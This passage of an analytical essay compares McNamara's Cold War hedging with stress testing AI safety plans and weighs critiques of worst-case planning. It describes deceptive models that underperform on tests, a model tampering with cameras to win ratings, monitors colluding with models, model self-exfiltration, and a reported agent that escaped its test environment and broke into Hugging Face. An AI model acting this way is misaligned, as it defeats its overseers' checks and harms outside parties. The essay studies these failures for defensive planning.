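McNamara preferred Poseidon, a larger missile for existing submarines. He compared the missiles' ten-year cost per thousand pounds of payload that would survive a Soviet attack. If the attack destroyed 10% of the land-based missiles, the cost was $4.9 million with the improved Minuteman and $12.5 million with Poseidon. If it destroyed 90%, Minuteman's cost rose to $44 million and Poseidon's stayed the same. People who practise robust decision making look for choices like Poseidon, which would cost more than Minuteman if the forecast was right but far less if it was badly wrong.

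He did not ask Johnson to buy it yet. His recommendations separated the cost of being able to respond from the cost of responding:

| Weapon | What McNamara approved | What he postponed or refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poseidon | Development by 1970, for $1.1 billion | Putting 352 missiles on 22 submarines, for another $700 million |
| Penetration aids for Minuteman | Development, for $178 million | The decision to install them |
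| Nike-X missile defence | Another year of development, for about $400 million | Deployment, for $12.7 billion over five years |
| A larger land-based missile | Further study | Development, for about $1.3 billion |
| A new strategic bomber | Extra work on its electronics, for $11 million | Developing and deploying 200 aircraft, for $8.9 billion |

Timing explains most of these decisions. The United States usually had three or four years' warning of a new Soviet weapon of this kind, and perhaps less for MIRVs. Poseidon took nearly five years, from late 1965 to August 1970. If McNamara had waited for evidence of Soviet MIRVs before starting, Poseidon could have arrived a year or two too late. He could put off a larger fallout shelter programme because shelters took less time to build than missile defences. He could also postpone a light missile defence against China, which he did not expect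 to pose a significant nuclear threat to the continental United States before 1975.

McNamara did not state a general rule, but his decisions imply that planners should look beyond the forecast to what an opponent could technically achieve before the planners could respond. If responding would take too long, they should first spend money on making it faster. This rule does not require a probability or a historical precedent, so it might also suit AI.

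The limit also depended on what the Soviet Union was likely to want, however. In the next year's version, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* (1966), McNamara described the combined threat as the worst case "against which we should hedge now". He acknowledged that more extreme threats were possible but dismissed them as too unlikely, given the state of Soviet technology and the cost. Even the threat he included would have raised Soviet spending on strategic forces by about 40%, so he still had to judge whether the Soviet Union was likely to want it. He made that judgment much further from the forecast than most planners would.

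The 1966 memorandum also shows how easily planners can go from keeping an option open to buying it. McNamara still had no evidence of Soviet MIRVs, and he had reduced the assumed MIRV threat and pushed it back, to 150 SS-9s carrying six warheads each by 1973. Yet he now recommended putting Poseidon on 31 submarines. He argued that it was better value than the existing missile, Polaris, and insured against a severe threat. But he wrote that the missiles and bombers together would be adequate against even the most extreme threat, so the stress test alone hardly required the purchase.

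The costs in the 1965 plan help explain the decision. Developing Poseidon and putting it on 22 submarines would cost $1.8 billion, including $1.1 billion for development. Once the government had paid for development to keep its options open, deploying the missile for the remaining $700 million looked cheap.

McNamara's successor, Clark Clifford, continued to use the method. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Clifford to President Johnson* (1968), he tested the forces against a "Greater-Than-Expected" threat and checked that the country had "timely and efficient options" to meet it.

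### McNamara on the arms race

McNamara defended this way of planning in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it (*"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, 1967). He wanted planners to be conservative about both the opponent's capabilities and intentions.

McNamara also said that the Soviet Union had few long-range missiles in 1961 but could have built many more. Not knowing whether it would, the United States built a large force as a precaution. He admitted that with better information, the United States would not have needed so many weapons. He thought the Soviet Union had expanded its own forces partly in response to the American buildup, which he called the "action-reaction phenomenon" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

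McNamara used the same reasoning against a heavy missile defence, which he said would lead the Soviet Union to build enough new missiles to cancel it out. In 1965 he had estimated that, with the defences already planned, a Soviet first strike in 1975 would kill 130 to 135 million Americans. A $35.7 billion programme, with interceptors around 47 cities, could reduce that to between 50 and 80 million. But if the Soviet Union responded with many more missiles and defences of its own, the deaths would rise to between 75 and 100 million, and the United States would have to spend another $11.7 billion to keep its ability to retaliate.

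Even after that response, the defences might save tens of millions of lives, and Kahn would have considered that difference worthwhile. McNamara answered that the Soviet Union could increase its offensive forces further, and that each increase would cost it much less than the matching American defence.

Despite making this case, McNamara announced a smaller system. It would cost $5 billion and protect the country against China, whose missiles did not yet threaten it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had been pressing for a larger one, and Congress had voted money to prepare for deployment, as McNamara's later *Draft Memorandum* to Johnson records. The editorial *The Wrong Race* (1967) quotes his warnings about the "mad momentum" of new nuclear weapons and about pressure to expand the system. TIME reported that some critics thought the system too small and others too large.

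### Was over-insurance harmless?

Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, argues against worst-case estimates in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Intelligence officers in the 1950s thought that an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. Garthoff objects that they treated the Soviet threat as fixed. If the United States armed itself against an exaggerated threat, the Soviet Union might arm in response, bringing the real threat closer to the estimate. Holding too much capital is expensive for a bank, but it doesn't make a recession more likely.

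In the mid-1950s, U.S. intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but it never had more than 150, plus about 50 that served as tankers. In December 1957, the agencies predicted that it would have up to 500 long-range missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. McNamara later recalled, in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, that when he took office the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300.

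The best reply is that forecasts can also be too low, and a planner who prepared only for the forecast in the 1950s or 1960s would have prepared for too small a threat. Garthoff himself records that the agencies expected about 700 Soviet medium-range bombers by 1958, and that by 1960 there were more than twice as many. The forecasts McNamara used were also too low. In 1965, the agencies expected at most 582 Soviet long-range missiles by mid-1968, and within a year McNamara had raised his estimate to between 600 and 700. His upper estimate for 1971 was 1,000, but by Garthoff's figures the Soviet Union reached 1,450 that year. Even the most severe case in the 1965 memorandum included only 650 missiles, because McNamara had concentrated on better technology rather than larger numbers.

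McNamara also avoided one of the mistakes that Garthoff describes. Estimators in the 1950s had often built the worst case into their forecasts, so policymakers could not easily tell what was likely from what was merely possible. McNamara kept the two separate and spent mainly on options for dealing with the more severe threat, so he could leave most of the money unspent if that threat never appeared.

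This reply justifies preparing for severe threats, but it doesn't show that the preparations are harmless. A study of submarine communications gives an opponent little to fear, but an accurate MIRV threatens the opponent's missiles whatever its owner intends. In 1965 McNamara recommended both preparing for Soviet MIRVs and producing American ones for Minuteman. He had calculated how the Soviet Union might respond to American missile defences but made no similar calculation for American MIRVs.

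The combined threat never arrived. A 1972 treaty kept missile defences small on both sides. The United States deployed MIRVs on Minuteman in 1970 and on Poseidon in 1971, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. The Soviet Union might have built them anyway, since its engineers were able to, as McNamara had assumed. But the Soviet MIRVs he prepared for in 1965 came only after American MIRVs had given Soviet planners a reason to want their own.

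## The case for testing AI safety plans against extreme scenarios

People who want AI safety plans tested against extreme scenarios reason much as McNamara did when he paid to develop Poseidon early. They expect the worst failures to leave too little time to organise a response, so they want someone to look for the plans' weak points now, even if nobody agrees how likely the scenarios are.

*Stress Testing and Reverse Stress Testing as a Model for AI Strategy* bases its case for testing AI safety plans against extreme scenarios partly on what developers leave out of those plans and partly, more convincingly, on arithmetic about safeguards that fail together.

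### Plans that stop at prevention

Chinese law divides the handling of an emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, rescue, and rebuilding. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compared developers' safety plans with these phases and found that the plans match the first two. They did not mean this as a criticism. They write that they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes, and they want Chinese regulators to make such plans compulsory.

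An AI safety plan needs to cover both preventing a disaster and responding to one. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons. The developer's plan probably describes the security that should have stopped the thief, but it is much less likely to specify whether cloud companies will search their machines for the stolen model, or who will warn the firms that sell synthetic DNA.

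Reporting rules fill part of this gap. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. But officials who receive these reports still need to know how to respond. A Chinese standards committee went further in September 2025 with guidelines covering all four phases for generative AI services. However, Zhang and colleagues note that China's rules so far mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

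Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accepts that prevention is still the best investment against an existential disaster. But he argues that even prevention that works 99% of the time will eventually fail, and that a society with no other defence can only respond to each new danger by demanding more prevention. He lists situations for which developers have set no triggers. In one, a cyberattack disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures, a scenario that falls between two hazards developers plan for separately. In another, a model copies itself out of the company's computers but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is.

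OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, which shows that developers can respond to trouble with their own models. Mengesha is more worried about cases in which several organisations have to act at once and have never discussed how to do it. No company has much reason to prepare for these cases alone, because it would pay for the preparations while everyone shared the benefit.

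### The dangers nobody listed

A plan can also fail because the people who wrote it never thought of the danger. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* made this complaint in a 2025 review of the plans of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. They think disaster is the most likely result of building superhuman AI, but most of their criticisms don't depend on that view.

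Collman and colleagues compared AI development to walking through a minefield. Developers had plans for the mines they could detect, and some were working on better detectors, but hardly any had planned for the mines they would miss. Anthropic, for example, named very persuasive models as a possible danger but left persuasion out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues objected that poor understanding of a risk is not evidence that it is small.

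They also point out that a model's abilities tend to improve together. A model that has crossed a threshold on the developer's list may well have crossed an unlisted one too, and safeguards built for the listed ability may not help. Tests can also miss abilities, especially if a model can underperform on purpose. None of the five developers had adequately allowed for this.

Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numbers for the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the risk they are willing to accept. This is the least convincing part of the criticism, because any number for dangers that nobody has thought of would be mostly guesswork, and Kahn's recovery times show how easily people build policy on a guess. They reply that a published guess at least gives critics something to correct. A reverse stress test addresses unforeseen dangers without a number. The tester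 assumes that the model has the dangerous ability and that the evaluations missed it, then asks what would still protect people.

The review is partly out of date, because OpenAI has replaced the December 2023 framework it covered and Anthropic now openly accepts that its models might mislead its tests. But one change to Anthropic's policy still matters. In 2023 the company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. By March 2025 it had removed that promise, though it had not yet dropped its commitment to pause. A promise to pause is worth little if the company would run out of money after three months, so a tester should ask each developer how long it could afford to pause.

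### Worst-case thinking in alignment research

Some alignment researchers have long used something like a reverse stress test on their own ideas. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training models on human ratings, described his version in 2021. He started with a specific failure, a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction, and tried to tell a plausible story in which a proposed training method produced such a model. If he could, he rejected the method, even if he thought the story unlikely.

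In one story, a model plans its actions by predicting what cameras will show, and people rate the predicted videos. The model comes to understand the world better than its raters do. It finds a plan that involves tampering with the cameras so that the video looks wonderful whatever is happening, and the raters give that plan the highest score. Christiano did not know whether this would ever happen, but he could find nothing in what he knew about the world that contradicted the story, and that was enough for him to keep looking for a better method.

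Bank regulators would find this a very loose standard of plausibility, but it does exclude some stories. Christiano added detail to each one until he could tell whether it was coherent. One story required a computer to simulate, in full physical detail, a world that included the computer itself, which is impossible. He abandoned that version, but a more careful one still showed the basic safety problem. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which he could not come up with a plausible story of failure.

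Later that year Buck Shlegeris, who worked on alignment at Redwood Research, listed several reasons for assuming the worst and complained that people confused them. The strongest is that an opponent may be deliberately looking for the worst case. If ten clever people check a deceptive model's proposals for traps, the model will look for a trap they would miss, so it doesn't help that most possible proposals are harmless. Training, by contrast, is not a search for deceptive models, so if few of the models it could produce are deceptive, that does offer protection. Shlegeris admitted that he had been confusing these cases himself.

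Another reason to test against extreme scenarios is that a plan that survives them should also work in easier conditions. Cryptographers assume that someone is reading every message for the same reason. People may also focus on bad cases because extra work makes the most difference there. And a project may face many dangers that are each unlikely, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels the training data. With 100 independent dangers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening is almost 10%.

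The reason for testing a scenario affects how a tester can answer the objection that it is far-fetched. A tester worried about a thief or a deceptive model can reply that such opponents look for far-fetched routes. If the worry is an accident, the tester has to argue that it is likely enough to matter, or that the precaution would be useful anyway.

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which now looks for ways to estimate a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings at least as well as by sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs. One of its best results does this for a simple type of network, using less computation than sampling. Its accuracy is measured as an average over random settings of the network's weights. If the approach ever works for large trained models, it might help with failures too rare for sampling to find.

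Much of the field has given up on finding a single dependable method and now layers several imperfect ones. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe this change and support it because they think no single technique can make catastrophe unlikely enough. Christiano looked for a story in which one method fails, but someone testing layered safeguards needs a story in which all of them fail.

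### Three safeguards and one shared condition

Dung and Mai explain why layered safeguards are attractive. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, all ten will fail together only once in 10 billion times. If they always fail for the same reason, they will all fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing. Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between, and even a modest overlap in why they fail makes it much more likely that they all fail together.

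In an invented example, a developer has three safeguards: a filter, a monitor and a human reviewer. Each fails in 5% of dangerous cases. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

Now suppose that some condition holds in 10% of dangerous cases and raises each safeguard's failure rate to 40%. The overall rate is still 5%, so the rate in the other cases, x, must be lower:

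0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9x = 0.05, which gives x = 1/90, or about 1.1%

If the condition is the only thing that links the failures, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.4³ + 0.9 × (1/90)³ ≈ 0.0064, or about 1 in 156

That is about 50 times as often as the developer expected, even though each safeguard is just as reliable as before. This is called common-cause failure, and testing each safeguard separately would not reveal it. A developer that tested only when the condition was absent would underestimate the risk even more. It would find that each safeguard failed in 1 of 90 cases, and might conclude that all three would fail together in 1 of 729,000.

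Testers can find the condition much more easily by working backwards from a joint failure to what could have caused it. In a million dangerous cases, all three safeguards would fail about 6,400 times, and the condition would be present in all but about one of those. The data also contain a warning sign, because once one safeguard has failed, any other fails in 32% of cases instead of 5%.

The table shows what the developer could do about it.

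| Change | How often every safeguard fails |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 156 |
| Add a fourth safeguard of the same quality that the same condition weakens | 1 in 391 |
| Add a fourth safeguard that fails in 20% of cases, whether or not the condition holds | 1 in 781 |
| Make the condition ten times rarer | About 1 in 1,560 |

A fourth safeguard that fails for different reasons than the first three is a better choice than one that fails for the same reasons, even if it fails four times as often as the others. Dung and Mai likewise recommend that researchers often favour techniques that fail in unusual ways over techniques that fail less often. Making the condition that causes shared failures rarer works even better, but the developer has to know what that condition is.

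The result depends heavily on the 40% failure rate. If the condition raised each safeguard's failure rate only to 20%, all three would fail in about 1 of 1,200 cases, still almost seven times as often as if they failed independently.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai tried to find out how much real model safety techniques overlap. They took seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, and judged each technique against each condition.

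| Condition | Techniques it could defeat, out of seven |
| --- | --- |
| The model behaves well in training but generalises in dangerous ways | 6 |
| The model's abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4, and perhaps 1 more |
| The model starts pretending to be aligned early in its development | 4 |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes the model misbehave broadly | 4 |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
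| AI systems collude with one another | 3, and perhaps 1 more |
| Developers will not accept the cost in performance or money | 2, and perhaps 1 more |

Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai judged that the same five conditions could make all three fail, so a developer that used them all would have much less protection than it might expect from three techniques.

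The techniques that would still work under most of these conditions have larger drawbacks. One is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company in a close race is unlikely to choose it. They see more promise in combining two techniques with smaller drawbacks. One trains models to debate each other in front of a human judge, and the other adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In their analysis, only dangerous generalisation would clearly cause both to fail.

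These are Dung and Mai's judgments about possible failures, and they call their analysis exploratory. Two techniques can also share a weakness without failing in the same cases. The paper is inconsistent in places. For example, its table rules out deception and collusion for a technique in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, but its text says both could occur. The paper also leaves out monitoring and evaluations, which developers' plans depend on heavily. It gives good reason to look for common causes of failure, but it doesn't establish how strong they are.

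### Where to look for a common cause

A tester can begin by listing the conditions each safeguard needs to work. Any condition that appears on several lists is a candidate for testing. The tester doesn't need probabilities and can rank the candidates roughly, as the FSA let British firms rank their routes to failure.

Commercial pressure would probably appear on most of the lists. If a rival released a stronger model a week before a planned launch, the evaluators might get two weeks instead of six, the product team might loosen a filter that annoys customers, and executives might be slower to accept a reviewer's objection. Each decision could look reasonable to the person making it. Collman and colleagues argue that competition also discourages developers from estimating the risk honestly. If so, the pressure would weaken the assessment as well as the safeguards.

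A wrong belief about what the model can do may be even more dangerous, because developers choose their other protections based on it. If the evaluations miss that the model can help with biological weapons, the developer may follow its plan correctly and still choose light security, basic filters and a wide release. Nobody would have a reason to raise the alarm, because every team would have done its job.

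Reliance on one monitoring method is a third candidate. Collman and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's February 2025 plan proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as the only safeguard for models able to undermine human control. DeepMind acknowledged that this might stop working as models improved. A monitor weaker than the model might miss what the model was doing, and a monitor that was a copy of the model might collude with it. Other safeguards can also depend on the monitor. If human reviewers see only what it flags, and the shutdown procedure begins with its alert, nobody will start the review or the shutdown when the monitor fails.

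### Too late to learn from mistakes

Most industries have found their common causes through accidents. Collman and colleagues note that people drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. That delay was terrible, but society could survive it because even the worst car crash kills a limited number of people. Nuclear and public health authorities likewise learned to coordinate over decades of practice, but Mengesha thinks AI failures may be too severe and too fast for institutions to learn this way.

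Van Loo's *Stress Testing Governance* gives a reason to doubt some people's hope that a smaller accident will come first and persuade governments to act. NASA staff saw insulating foam break off the space shuttle's fuel tank on several launches, and once it damaged a wing. Because the shuttle came home each time, they took the foam less seriously. In 2003, foam punctured *Columbia*'s wing and seven astronauts died.

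Christiano is more hopeful, and thinks researchers can study many of the relevant failures safely in the laboratory. That may be true of a model that cheats on its training task, but it seems harder to reproduce a week in which two companies, a cloud provider and a government agency all have to respond to a stolen model. A simulated crisis may be the only safe way to practise for failures like that.

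### A registry of responses

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of crisis scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans for these scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. Filings would be dated and in a standard format so the authority could compare them and point out gaps and overlaps. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. The library could be open to a wide audience, with access to the filings limited to the organisations that needed them.

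In the stolen model scenario, the developer might file a plan to send identifying details to cloud companies within an hour. The cloud companies might promise to search their machines within twelve hours of a government request. The agency might plan to make that request after a legal review that takes three days. Each plan is sensible, but together they would give the thief more than three days, and the authority could see this as soon as it compared the filings. The ECB found a similar problem when it compared 110 banks' rescue plans.

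Mengesha also cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which people had to contribute money to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was. With a registry, participants could learn how the others intend to respond, which might make each of them more willing to prepare, even though they still would not know where the threshold lies for AI.

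Governments could discourage empty promises by rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or contracts. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if its declared trigger occurred and it did nothing. The bond is the most doubtful part of the proposal, because a company that can lose money over a trigger will want to define it vaguely or set it very high, and will dispute whether it has occurred. British and European bank supervisors kept the direct consequences of their reverse tests light, partly to get honest answers.

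Mengesha acknowledges other ways the registry could fail. Companies may file impressive plans that they cannot carry out, or persuade the authority to drop inconvenient scenarios. Everyone may feel safer merely because the filings exist. He would start with a set of scenarios, some willing participants, someone to review the filings and regular tabletop exercises, which some groups already run for AI. That order seems sensible, since a small trial would show whether anyone learns anything new from the filings.

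### Testing the agencies as well

A registry would help little if the agency named in it could not do its part. In 2022, Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, argued that Congress should require stress tests of government agencies as well as banks. He wanted the tests to examine the agencies' decisions in a crisis, such as which meetings they would call and which approvals they would speed up.

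His main example is Crimson Contagion, a 2019 exercise in which the US Department of Health and Human Services simulated a pandemic that infected 110 million Americans. Twelve federal agencies, twelve states and 87 hospitals took part. The exercise exposed shortages of ventilators and other supplies, but the organisers did not consider whether the country could rapidly expand testing for the virus. In early 2020, slow approval of laboratories' tests was one of the most damaging failures in the American response to COVID-19. South Korea had learned from a 2015 outbreak and passed a law allowing immediate approval of tests in an emergency.

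He also describes a hurricane exercise for New Orleans that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) put off for more than five years and held in 2004. The script closely resembled Hurricane Katrina, which struck a year later. But FEMA had cut the funding and dropped the scenario in which water broke through the levees, and the final report came too late to change much.

Van Loo criticises such exercises because agencies can choose whether and when to hold them, usually keep the results private, often show too little imagination, and avoid grading themselves. In both exercises the organisers fixed the amount of harm in advance, so participants never learned how many lives a better decision would have saved. Van Loo recommends regular compulsory tests with outside oversight, staff whose job is to imagine unfamiliar crises, and published results that estimate the harm caused by poor preparation.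 An AI exercise could report, for example, how much longer a stolen model stayed in use because an agency hesitated.

Van Loo would consider similar requirements for private companies whose failures could do great harm to people outside the company, and he names large technology firms as candidates. Frontier AI developers fit that description at least as well. He admits that there is little direct evidence that the tests improve agencies' performance, because the crises are rare and no two are alike. He calls his recommendations working hypotheses.

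Such tests can also lead to precautions that help in more than one crisis, as a bank's clean backup does. Van Loo imagines digital assistants advising millions of people to move their savings to the same bank, which could cause a run on the banks they leave. Regulators might respond by requiring a way to pause automated financial advice. The same pause would help if hackers took over the assistants and began to empty accounts, even if its designers had never considered such an attack.

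## The case against extreme scenarios as a guide to AI policy

Van Loo's pause on automated financial advice came from an imagined crisis. A critic could just as easily imagine one in which the pause traps people's savings in a failing bank. If each story counts as evidence, a regulator can justify almost any rule. This is one of several objections to basing AI policy on extreme scenarios. Some apply to every such scenario, and others only to scenarios used badly.

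### Imagination in place of probability

In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the American security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) objects to imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. People who do this count the risks of an action and ignore its benefits. They expect its supporters to prove that disaster is impossible, and they focus more on what they can imagine than on what they know. The same reasoning can also support either side of an argument. For example, a nuclear power station might melt down, but without it the country might run short of electricity and descend into anarchy.

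Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, gives the example of the "1% doctrine", which Dick Cheney reportedly favoured as US vice president. It held that if a terrible attack had a 1% chance, the government should respond as if the attack were certain. A government that did so could spend up to 100 times what the expected loss would justify.

The harm comes from acting as if the disaster were certain, which a stress test doesn't require. McNamara estimated the cost of each response to an extreme Soviet threat, and at first spent money mainly on keeping options open. Testers can also consider both scenarios in which a technology causes harm and scenarios in which it prevents harm. For example, a regulator considering restrictions on a biology model could imagine one pandemic that the model helped to start and another that it could have helped to stop. Faster vaccine production would be useful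 in both.

Schneier warns that worst-case thinking can cause dangerous escalation, and the arms race suggests that this objection is harder to answer. But he mainly argues against basing policy on one frightening scenario, and a well-run stress test uses several.

He has also criticised the search for new plots, and in *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security* (2009) he called it embarrassing that the US government had hired novelists to think up terrorist attacks. He blamed the attacks of 11 September 2001 largely on poor coordination within the FBI rather than a lack of imagination. If he is right, an exercise with a dull plot could still be useful, as long as it tested whether officials shared information.

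### Fear and small probabilities

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has studied why frightening stories affect people so strongly. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he uses the title phrase for the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is.

He describes an experiment in which people said what they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty. The median answer was $1 when the chance of the penalty was 1%, and $18 when it was 99%. Others, who faced a painful but harmless electric shock instead, would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of it and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, so making the shock 99 times as likely raised the price by less than half. Similarly, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) found in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that people given a vivid description of cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water would pay the same to remove the risk even when it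 was ten times as large.

A legislature that hears a vivid account of an AI-designed plague might therefore pass the same law whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Reassurance may not help much. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing a small risk made people more worried, even when they mostly heard that it was tiny.

Sunstein doesn't conclude that people should ignore worst cases. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he argues that people also neglect real dangers, and that a vivid reminder of what can go wrong may persuade them to protect themselves. Such a reminder could have helped bank boards before 2007. In a footnote to the 2002 essay, he also makes an exception for cases in which nobody can assign a probability. In those cases, people might do well to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

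Many AI risks seem to fit that exception, but maximin is hard to apply when every option has a catastrophic worst case. A country might fear that a hostile rival will overtake it if it restricts AI, or that it will lose control of its own systems if it doesn't. Maximin then has the same problem Schneier described, because worst-case stories can support either side.

A more practical remedy is to compare several scenarios side by side, as British firms did when they ranked their routes to failure. People judge small risks somewhat better this way, though far from perfectly. In one study that Sunstein cites, people who compared two reductions in the risk of serious injury would pay only 20% more for the one three times as large. Probability neglect is a good reason not to show politicians a single dramatic scenario just before a vote, but a weaker reason not to give trained testers a ranked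 list.

### Numbers that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the more basic argument that AI catastrophes have no sound probability to neglect. More broadly, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to be as transformative as electricity or the internet, but to spread slowly and stay under human control.

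An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would happen. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor call these estimates "pseudo-quantification".

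Differences in probability can reverse a decision. Suppose a $50 billion programme would prevent a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. If the probability of the disaster is 10%, the programme prevents an expected loss of $1 trillion, 20 times its cost. If the probability is 0.1%, the expected loss is $10 billion, a fifth of the programme's cost.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano estimated a one-in-three chance that, unless AI development slows, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, as Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*. Few people know the field better, but a reader still can't check why the figure is one in three rather than one in thirty.

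*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that numbers make forecasters accountable, because others can see whose predictions about AI progress come true. This is a good defence of forecasts about the next year or two, but it doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to check the prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations resolved the uncertainty. But the astronomers had seven years, and observing the asteroid didn't affect the risk. AI developers are building the systems whose safety is in doubt, and may finish them before the research is done.

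Politicians have made a cruder version of the argument. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes members of Congress who opposed a California AI safety bill because there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Taken literally, that standard would block action to prevent any catastrophe that hasn't already happened. Narayanan and Kapoor don't go that far; they accept that concrete evidence may come too late.

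### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor reject expected-value calculations as a way to choose policies. They instead recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit and recover from harm whatever its source. Governments could build early warning systems, require reports of AI incidents, protect whistleblowers, hire technical experts and help defenders adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call many of these "no regret" policies because they would help whether or not superintelligence arrives.

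*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, would be hard to enforce. Nuclear nonproliferation was enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and openly available models are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions might give defenders a little time, but a government that wanted more would have to control model releases, then research, and perhaps the movements of researchers.

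They argue that such powers need a strong justification when they respond to harm that hasn't happened, burden companies that didn't cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. A single barrier is also fragile, because one discovery that made training cheap could defeat it.

The obvious weakness of resilience is that governments have neglected it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this and explain that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies by executive order. They may be right that the harder course is better, but it depends on governments becoming more competent, which may not happen.

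Resilience also helps only if something remains to recover, and even Mengesha puts prevention first against an existential disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor's latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), favours a broad set of defences that includes alignment as well as resilience, though it says that resilience is the most neglected part and "must become central".

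### Which of their premises still hold?

The 2025 essay's best-supported premise is that economic change will be slow. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about safety, accepted this in 2026, when economic growth was average and US unemployment was below 5%. But slow adoption offers little protection against misuse because, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, an attacker doesn't have to wait for offices and hospitals to reorganise around AI.

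Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in early testing looks weaker. In 2025 they argued that a system that took instructions too literally would fail in unimportant settings long before anyone trusted it with important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might try to steal them, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it. But in July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models pursued a cybersecurity benchmark so aggressively that it escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the failure did appear during testing, as they predicted. But it also harmed an outside company, so developers can't count on early failures being contained.

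Their account of hacking is also out of date. In May 2026 they noted that society had already adapted to "superhuman" tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. People generally still have to work out how to exploit the flaws these tools find. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra could work out the exploits too.

They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that events have falsified these predictions or soon will. The prediction about persuasion is hard to settle, because researchers cannot ethically try to talk people into doing themselves serious harm.

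The biggest question is whether AI can take over AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation to grow gradually, and they now study the possibility of a sudden change. In their group's first experiments, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. That is evidence against full automation of open-ended research at the time, but the experiments predate Astra, and such results go out of date within months. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break of the kind that extreme-scenario planners prepare for, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their successors.

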